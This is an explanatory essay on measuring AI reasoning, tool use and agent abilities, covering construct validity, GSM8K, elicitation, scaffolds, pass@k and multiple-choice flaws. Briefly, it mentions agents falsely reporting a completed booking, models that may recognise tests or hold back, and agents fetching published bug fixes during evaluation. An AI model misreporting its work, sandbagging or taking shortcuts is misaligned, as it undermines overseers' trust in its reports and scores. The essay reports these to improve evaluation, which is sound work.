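# Turning questions about AI reasoning, tool use and long-horizon action into measurable tasks

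## From a question about ability to a task with a score

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Systems built on such models now answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. People deciding whether to rely on these systems want to know whether they can reason, use tools such as a search engine or a company's database, and complete long pieces of work on their own. Researchers can't observe these abilities directly, so they set tasks, score the results and infer the abilities from the scores.

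Psychologists have long had the same trouble measuring intelligence and personality, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A construct is an ability or trait that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour. An operationalization is the choice of tasks, conditions and scoring rule used to measure it. In AI, the result is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that hardly anyone outside research cares about the score on a given mathematics benchmark. They care whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file a tax return or teach a child.

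### From "can it reason?" to a percentage

"Can this model reason?" is too loose to test, so somebody has to decide which kind of reasoning is meant. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) borrows a distinction from social science between the background concept, which is the loose idea behind a word, and the systematised concept, which is an explicit definition that researchers can build a test on. GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021, is a simple and very widely used example. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues narrowed "reasoning" to multi-step mathematical reasoning with elementary arithmetic. They saw the difficulty as interpreting the question properly and then working through the steps.

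A definition sets the task space, which is all the problems that fit the definition. For GSM8K, these are word problems that take two to eight steps and require at most early algebra. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical one: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. How many does she sell in all? The answer is 72.

Nobody can test a model on every possible problem, so a benchmark uses a sample. For GSM8K, contractors wrote about 8,500 problems, of which 1,000 form the test. Other workers then solved every problem, and the researchers repaired or discarded those on which the answers differed. A second check on a smaller batch still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues took as the share of faulty ones. That estimate was probably too low, since one of the three example problems in their paper has a wrong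 answer. In it, six people at a party drink from 36 cans of soda. Three of them take three cans each, two take four each and one takes five, for a total of 22. That leaves 14 cans, but the printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the total and gets 11. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reviewed 300 GSM8K problems and removed 26, nearly 9%, as badly written, including one in which a farmer's ten stalls become twenty halfway through. Their text, however, puts the error rate at 5%.

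The conditions under which a model works can also change its score a great deal, even on the same problems. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, because the models of 2021 often made arithmetic mistakes. They also had the models write out their steps. When they trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give only the answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. When they let a model of that size write 100 solutions to each problem and had a second model pick the best, it slightly outscored a model almost thirty times larger that had one attempt. Smaller details matter too. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, put five worked examples before each question, and had to raise the limit on answer length because the default cut some models off mid-solution.

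A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For GSM8K it is a program that compares the final number with the answer key, a rule called exact match. This check is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. The check can also reject correct answers in an unexpected format. Zhang and colleagues found this with software that took the last number in a response as the answer, though correcting a subset by hand did not change their main findings. *Revisiting GSM Symbolic*, which re-runs similar problems on newer models, keeps the last-number rule so that its results stay comparable with older ones.

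The metric turns the grader's verdicts into a score, usually the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The score could instead be the percentage solved at least once in 100 attempts, which would be higher. Either score has sampling error. For a score of 95% on 1,000 problems, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model could easily be luck if only the totals are compared.

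The last step is to decide what to claim from the score. "It scored 95% on GSM8K" is a fact about one test. "It can solve school word problems" generalises from the sample to the task space, and GSM8K supports this claim well. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics. "It can reason" generalises much further, and they would have liked the benchmark's creators to discuss how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general. That seems right, since general reasoning is what most people care about.

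Benchmarks can also become less useful over time through contamination and saturation. Contamination occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data or in sources it can look up during the test. Public benchmarks like GSM8K are exposed to this. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems of matching difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests partial memorisation, but the strongest models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five scores on each of 60 benchmarks with the expected noise and found 29 saturated. GSM8K was saturated by early 2025. Leading models scored around 95%, some developers had stopped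 reporting it, and the share of problems that Vendrow and colleagues found faulty was larger than the share the best models got wrong.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct. Theorists disagree about what makes a measurement valid, but in practice researchers look for a few recognised kinds of evidence.

Face validity is the weakest kind. A test has it if it looks like a test of the right thing. GSM8K has it because somebody working out how many cans are left over seems to be reasoning. Content validity requires tasks that cover every important part of the construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a "tool use" benchmark that counts only how often a model's requests to other programs succeed, because that is easy to score automatically. A model that sent perfectly formed requests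 to the wrong program would do well on it.

Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting in which people would use the system. Answering medical exam questions, for example, is very different from helping doctors in practice. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts performance elsewhere, even if the test looks artificial. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics contest that pupils sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to work out neatly, so a high score might not predict success on the same kinds of problem with awkward numbers.

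The remaining two kinds need results from many models on many tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs do not agree too closely. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Rankings were mostly similar across benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, which is convergent evidence, but often differed across benchmarks of the same safety property, such as refusing harmful requests.

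The discriminant evidence was worse. Rankings on one "reasoning" benchmark matched rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other "reasoning" benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other tests of bias. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it is bad at drawing conclusions from a text. Desai and colleagues did not separate out a general ability that may raise all scores, so their result does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same in a model, but it does mean that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence for reasoning in particular.

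### How published benchmarks make these choices

Bean and colleagues did the largest check of this kind on the benchmark literature. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts to leave 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, one reviewer filled in a long questionnaire about the construct, tasks, metric and claims, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

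Reasoning was among the most commonly measured subjects, at 18.5% of benchmarks. Most papers (78.2%) defined their construct, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain English. Exact match was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the other 84% a reader has little means of telling whether a lead is due to chance. And 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

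Two reviewers assessed each of 46 randomly chosen papers and gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much lower on some of the questions behind the headline figures: 48.8% on whether a definition was contested and 31.7% on how closely the tasks resembled real use. On whether a paper defined its construct at all, the reviewers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The exact percentages for definitions and realism are therefore uncertain, though reviewers would have to have misjudged many papers for "under 10%" to really be a majority. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, since a reader can look for the tests in each paper.

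The review also does not cover benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 or those that companies release without peer review, and the newer tests of agents include many of both. It does not show that any particular benchmark is invalid, because a test can be good even if its paper omits the argument for it.

### Why some abilities are harder to operationalize than knowledge

Factual knowledge is comparatively easy to test. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, nearly everyone agrees on what counts as knowing the answer, the answer key is one word, and how the model got it hardly matters. None of this holds for reasoning, tool use or long-horizon action (work that takes many dependent steps).

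People disagree about how to define abilities such as reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning means reaching correct conclusions will accept a GSM8K score as it stands, but anyone who doesn't count repeating a memorised solution as reasoning will want to know what was in the training data, so the score alone cannot settle the disagreement.

A single result can also depend on several sub-abilities. A wrong answer in GSM8K may come from misreading the story, a slip in arithmetic or a bad plan. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks had a composite construct of this sort. Results on tool use and long tasks depend on even more, because these tasks test an agent, which is a model run in a loop where it acts, sees the result and acts again. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and the loop itself. The environment is everything the agent can observe and change,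 such as files, databases, programs or simulated people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score always reflects the model and scaffold together, so a poor result may come from either.

The process matters as well as the answer. In a word problem, the process is the written reasoning, which can be wrong even when the final number is right. For an agent, it is the trajectory, the full record of its steps and observations in one attempt, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The agent's own account of the result is not enough either, because it may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Anthropic therefore recommends checking the database. This is an end-state check, which grades the condition in which the agent leaves its environment. Even a careful test can misjudge an unexpected solution. On a simulated airline-booking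 task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure.

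## What it means to say that a model can do something

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. It differs from a performance, which is what the system did on one occasion, and from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A grader judges one attempt under one set of conditions, but a claim about capability also covers attempts the system hasn't made yet.

A system can have every capability a task needs and still fail because of its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The two gambles pay $15 and $5 on average, so the $30 gamble is the best choice. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, even if both can calculate these averages.

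With a capability, more is never worse. A standard model from psychological testing gives the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how steeply the chance rises around the point where the two are equal. At that point the chance is 50%, and it keeps rising with θ. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so success is likely only in a band between too little and too much. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone.

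### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

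Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. So psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which an object floated with nothing under it, and the infants stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface. They knew more about gravity than their handling of toys suggested. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack language than their failure to speak.

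Firestone finds both patterns in image-recognition programs. Some programs, which had to pick from a fixed list of labels, confidently labelled visual noise a "crossword puzzle". People given such a list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. But nine programs of this type did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people need six examples, and the best program was still not clearly above chance after a million. Nothing about the test conditions seemed to explain this, so Firestone took it as a real inability of those programs.

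Comparisons between people and language models can be unfair because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the people in a study may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

The distinction gives researchers a reason to check whether a model that fails a task still has the competence, but no criterion for deciding that it does. Harding and Sharadin propose one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from the conditional analysis of ability, an old idea in philosophy that being able to do something means you would do it if you tried. They define a model as able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". These conditions include the prompt, the scaffold and the rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities.

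The word "reliably" rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It could produce the answer to any question, but nobody would conclude that it can do algebra. "Tries" rules out coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

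A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task. This does not require a mind. A simple behavioural test is whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. The model that always answers 57 fails this test, while a model that tries to add but gets the sum wrong can pass it. To evaluate a capability, researchers would run many tasks under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

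Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and in a task like translation nearly any change to the input matters. The conditional analysis itself also faces a well-known objection. Developers train models to refuse requests for hate speech, for example. In practice this makes the model try less often, and the right prompt can still bring the ability out. But if training were so thorough that no prompt ever got the model to try, "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true, yet it seems wrong to say that the model can write hate speech. One repair is to require that the model have a real chance of producing some action that would lead to success.

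### Three hard cases

*A model succeeds with only one prompt.* If that prompt merely makes the task clear, the model's failures with other prompts look like failures of performance. Under the conditional analysis, the model also has the ability, because one set of conditions is enough. Harding and Sharadin would even compare two models by giving each its own best prompt, as long as the prompt doesn't give away the answer. This seems right as a claim about the model, but it doesn't much help a customer who doesn't know the prompt. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment, where the company may fix most of the conditions.

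*A model succeeds only with a calculator.* What this shows depends on which ability is in question. When Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator for school word problems, they removed an obstacle to showing whether a model could work out which sums to do. But if the question is whether the model can multiply, the calculator does the multiplying. The conditional analysis has trouble with this. If the calculator counts as a background condition, a model that sends every multiplication to it is "able to multiply". The model also passes the test for trying, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin allow that especially complex scaffolding amounts to a new model, but a calculator is not complex. It is simpler to attribute the result to the whole configured system, as Zhu and Cai (2026) do in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.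 On that view, the model with the calculator can multiply, but nobody has yet shown that the model can do so alone.

Suppose a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. On a yes-or-no question, this would be far worse than guessing. But if the only correct answer is 20 tokens long, a program choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would succeed about once in 10^100 attempts. Random choice doesn't explain a model succeeding once in a hundred, so the model may well have some competence. Still, a 1% success rate is not reliable by any ordinary standard, so on the conditional analysis the model lacks the ability, at least under those conditions.

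The analysis doesn't specify how reliably a model must succeed to count as able to do something. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also defines capability as a chance of success above a threshold, to exclude lucky guesses, but the threshold can be any number above 0 and up to 1. Harding and Sharadin accept that the right threshold depends on the ability, since even one success may be too many if the output is dangerous. It also depends on what is available besides the model. If a program can check answers, a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.99^100), and a thousand attempts are nearly certain to produce one.

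### What success and failure show

Success is good evidence of ability unless a shortcut explains it. Contamination is one such shortcut. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of questions about cause and effect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked agents to fix bugs in real software. In early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

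Failure is harder to interpret. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the model having it. A common example is a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake may come from the form of the input rather than from poor reasoning.

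A failure is evidence of inability only if elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance through prompts, scaffold, tools and budget. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, and check whether it had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Keeping the sets separate matters because the best result from fifty prompts tried on the test itself would be partly luck.

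A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or hold back, so even careful elicitation may understate what it can do. Researchers can't try every prompt, so they can't prove that a model can't do something. But they can rule out the most likely obstacles one at a time, as the project with Nim did, and the case for inability gets stronger each time.

### How much elicitation changes a score

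The effect of a larger token budget on a model's benchmark score ranges from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised scores by an average of 11.7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million raised them by 11.9. But on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit is already as high as 16 million, going to 30 million raised them by only 0.3.

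The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points comes from twelve problems, so it represents between one and two of them. The scoring was also generous, because a model could submit many answers and got credit if any was right. In half the runs, it learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who asks a model a question they can't answer can't give it this feedback.

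Still, a tight token budget can hide ability, and it may hide more in newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model had hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Those failures are weak evidence of whether it could have finished.

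The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. On the biology data tasks of *SpatialBench* (2025), the same model scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% in three scaffolds.

Differences like these can be partly chance, because the same agent doesn't get the same result every time. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in three scaffolds and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. But one scaffold, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one Qwen model, which often hit a limit on response length that OpenCode did not work around. With one DeepSeek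 model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the scaffold had little effect on success. Across three models and three scaffolds, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

Outside programming, the scaffold may matter more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of models agree across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing published research to 0.15 on one of web browsing, though the lower figure is very uncertain. In any domain, a badly connected scaffold can greatly lower a score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. So a failure in a coding scaffold is fairly good evidence about the model only if the scaffold is mature and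 properly connected.

### Two measures for repeated attempts

Since results vary between runs, researchers often have a model attempt each task several times. Two common scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

Suppose a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes:

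pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools for coding agents, uses three runs per task and k = 2. If one of the three runs succeeds, two of the three possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 67% and pass^2 is zero. Putting the observed success rate of one third into 1 − (1 − p)^2 would give 56%. This simpler method underestimates pass@2 on average.

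Both estimates need at least k independent runs of the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes what happens when software counts the tests of a single program as separate attempts. A program that passed four of its ten tests got a pass@5 of 97.6%, even though it was only one attempt. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers have the more basic problem of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run.

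Very different models can have the same average score. For example, model A might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The figures for B come from 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. That is its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a task, and also of failing eight times in a row.

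Pass@k measures whether a model can do a task at all, given several attempts. It is the right measure when somebody can tell which attempt worked, as with a proof that a computer checks, or when a single success is enough to do damage, as with an attacker breaking into a network. For these purposes B is far better, and extra attempts with A waste money. Pass^k measures whether a model succeeds every time, which a company should know before letting an agent handle refunds. A is better here, provided the company can find out which half of the tasks it solves. The average measures how likely one attempt at a randomly chosen task is to succeed.

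Real models fall somewhere between A and B. METR examined how GPT-5, a 2025 model, performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, about the length at which it was predicted to succeed half the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, its pass@8 about 67% and its pass^8 about 33%.

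## Why multiple-choice tests leave these questions open

In a multiple-choice question, the test-taker picks one answer from a list. The wrong answers are called distractors. The American educator Frederick Kelly devised the format in 1914 to measure schoolchildren's reading quickly, and AI researchers adopted it largely because a computer can mark it. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, at least 40% used multiple choice and 18.5% used nothing else.

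Three such benchmarks have been especially influential. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, has four-option questions, mostly from student exams, on 57 subjects. MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024, has 12,000 questions with ten options each. GPQA, from 2023, has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Its 198 most difficult questions make up GPQA Diamond.

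The best models have little left to gain on these tests. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard is 89.8%, by a Google model from 2025. On GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, since archived, had a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released that month, reports 96.0% for Astra and 92.6% to 94.6% for five other models. The highest and lowest of these six scores differ by about seven questions. OpenAI does not report MMLU or MMLU-Pro scores for Astra.

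The argument that such scores say little about reasoning, tool use or long work has five premises:

1. Choosing an answer is easier than producing one.
2. The options contain clues.
3. The order and format of the options change the score.
4. A correct choice does not show how the model reached it.
5. Nothing responds to the model, so the test cannot show whether it can act, notice an error or recover.

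Better test design can deal with most of the trouble that the options cause. It can't make a fixed list of questions respond.

### Choosing and producing

Someone who has no idea of the answer to a four-option question still has a one-in-four chance of getting it right. The standard correction for this assumes that the test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With m options, the expected score is

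s = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 55% on four-option questions into (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 40%. This corresponds to a model that can answer 40 out of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of those right. Some exams instead take off a third of a point for each wrong answer, which gives the same result (55 − 45/3 = 40).

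Few test-takers guess blindly, so the score alone isn't enough to determine how much a model knows. A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia may still know that it isn't Paris or Tokyo. If it can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, half its guesses succeed, and a score of 55% means it knows only 10% of the answers (10 plus half of the remaining 90). If it can rule out one option each time, the same score means it knows 32.5%. Wrong options based on common mistakes can have the opposite effect and make guesses succeed less often than chance.

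One remedy is to ask about each option separately. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) does this with a scoring rule from educational testing that gives partial credit for partial knowledge. A model that accepts only the right option gets 1 point. If it accepts the right option along with others, it gets 1 divided by the number accepted. It gets 0.25 if it rejects all four options, and nothing if it accepts only wrong ones.

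The options also let a model check its answer. If it calculates 17 and 17 isn't on the list, it can rule that answer out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models typically tried to solve a question first and, if their result wasn't among the options, tried again or went through the options one by one.

The same researchers measured how much the answer options affect results, using MATH, a set of competition problems that exists in multiple-choice and free-answer versions. A program can check the free answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the chance-corrected agreement between its results on the two versions was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer without the options.

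Some tasks, such as reviewing other models' work, do require a model to choose between answers. But Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, estimate that only 7.2% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for an evaluation or comparison. Most users want the model to write something, and how well a model picks good answers is an unreliable guide to how well it produces them.

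### Clues in the options

If the answer options contained no clues, a model that never saw the question would do no better than chance. In their 2024 paper, Balepur and colleagues tested this with four open models on MMLU, the school science test ARC and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. They gave each model 5 to 25 solved examples, then the options without the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat always picking the most common answer letter. The best result was 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a computer wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped the models tell them apart.

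Chandak and colleagues looked for clues more aggressively by training Qwen3-4B, another small model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On options held out from training, it got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Corrected for guessing, the MMLU-Pro score implies that the model knows the answers to 34% of the questions, though it saw none of them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, and they seem easier to tell from the right answers.

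But a model may also do well without seeing the question by working it out from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the options-only test with 12 newer models and read samples of their written reasoning. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle instead. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the question. On ARC, the questions that models inferred matched the original 83% of the time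 when they answered correctly and 9% when they answered incorrectly. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but these samples passed three standard checks.

The number of questions that look faulty depends heavily on whether we count cases in which a model inferred the question from the answer options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for flaws in 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% when cases in which they had inferred the question were excluded. Removing every question with a shortcut from the 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

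Options-only accuracy overstates how much models cheat, because in the normal test the model has the question and doesn't need to infer it. Still, users rarely supply four possible answers with their questions, so any help the model gets from the options is missing in practice.

### Order, format and wording

A model's answer can depend on the position of the correct option. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT were notably sensitive to order on several tests, including parts of MMLU. In their position paper on the multiple-choice format, Balepur and colleagues list other changes that have altered scores, such as replacing the letters A, B and C with P, Q and R. The answer can also differ depending on whether the software takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability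 or lets the model write its answer.

Shuffling the options is a simple fix for position bias. A model that always picks the first of four options may do well under one order, but its average score over all orders is 25%, the same as random guessing.

The order of the options may also have little effect on newer models' total scores. The research group Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that companies reported with scores from its own runs. The company's score and Epoch AI's were 86.4% and 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.1% and 70.7% for Qwen 3, and 48.6% and 51.3% for Mistral Large. All three differences are small enough to be chance. A model that gets 96% of the questions right also can't be losing many points to the order of the options.

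Badly written questions are harder to repair. Balepur and colleagues checked their 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use, such as having only one right answer and plausible distractors. When they removed the questions that broke two or more rules, some of the ten models moved by up to two places in the ranking. Removing the same number of questions at random had less effect. The labels from the models that flagged violations matched human annotators' labels only moderately well, so the exact number of bad questions is uncertain.

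Attempts to improve a benchmark can add new errors. In MMLU-Pro, 22% of questions were flagged for having more than one correct answer, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", but one of the added "wrong" answers is "does not change", which means the same thing.

### Leaving out the options

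More options make lucky guesses rarer, since blind guessing gives 10% with ten options instead of 25% with four. Filtering out bad distractors also helps but is difficult to do thoroughly. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag that its creators filtered partly to reduce clues. Without seeing the questions, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

They therefore recommend removing the options. In their method, answer matching, a model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model then gets the question, that answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging an answer with no reference. On MATH, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.97 with the program that checks answers. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the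 reference answer but only 0.72 when judging without it.

Most subjects have no program that can check free answers, so the researchers also compared the method with human graders on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The graders used web search and calculators and spent more than a minute on each response. Good matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice results agreed much less with the human graders. The rankings also changed, with some smaller chat models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, moving up and some open models, including Gemma-3 27B, falling.

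Removing the answer options from GPQA Diamond lowered scores by more than 20 percentage points, and the best model in the study, from mid-2025, got about 60%. This made the test harder again, but it won't necessarily keep the test useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed options or similar formats and 31 with open answers.

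Answer matching doesn't suit every question. A question like "Which of these best describes..." makes no sense without the list, and other questions have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions for these reasons, and a larger share of the remaining ones were about science and mathematics. They also did not test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a vague answer or several answers at once, and model graders make other mistakes. Still, free answers are the better default when a question has one clear answer, because they remove guessing among options, clues in the options and the effects of their order.

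### A right answer without its working

A model may choose option C because it reasoned correctly, remembered the question, ruled out the alternatives or got lucky, and the recorded answer is the same in each case. Balepur and colleagues cite research in which models answered a reading question correctly but often gave wrong explanations when asked about the steps behind it. In other work, models struggled to explain why the wrong options were wrong.

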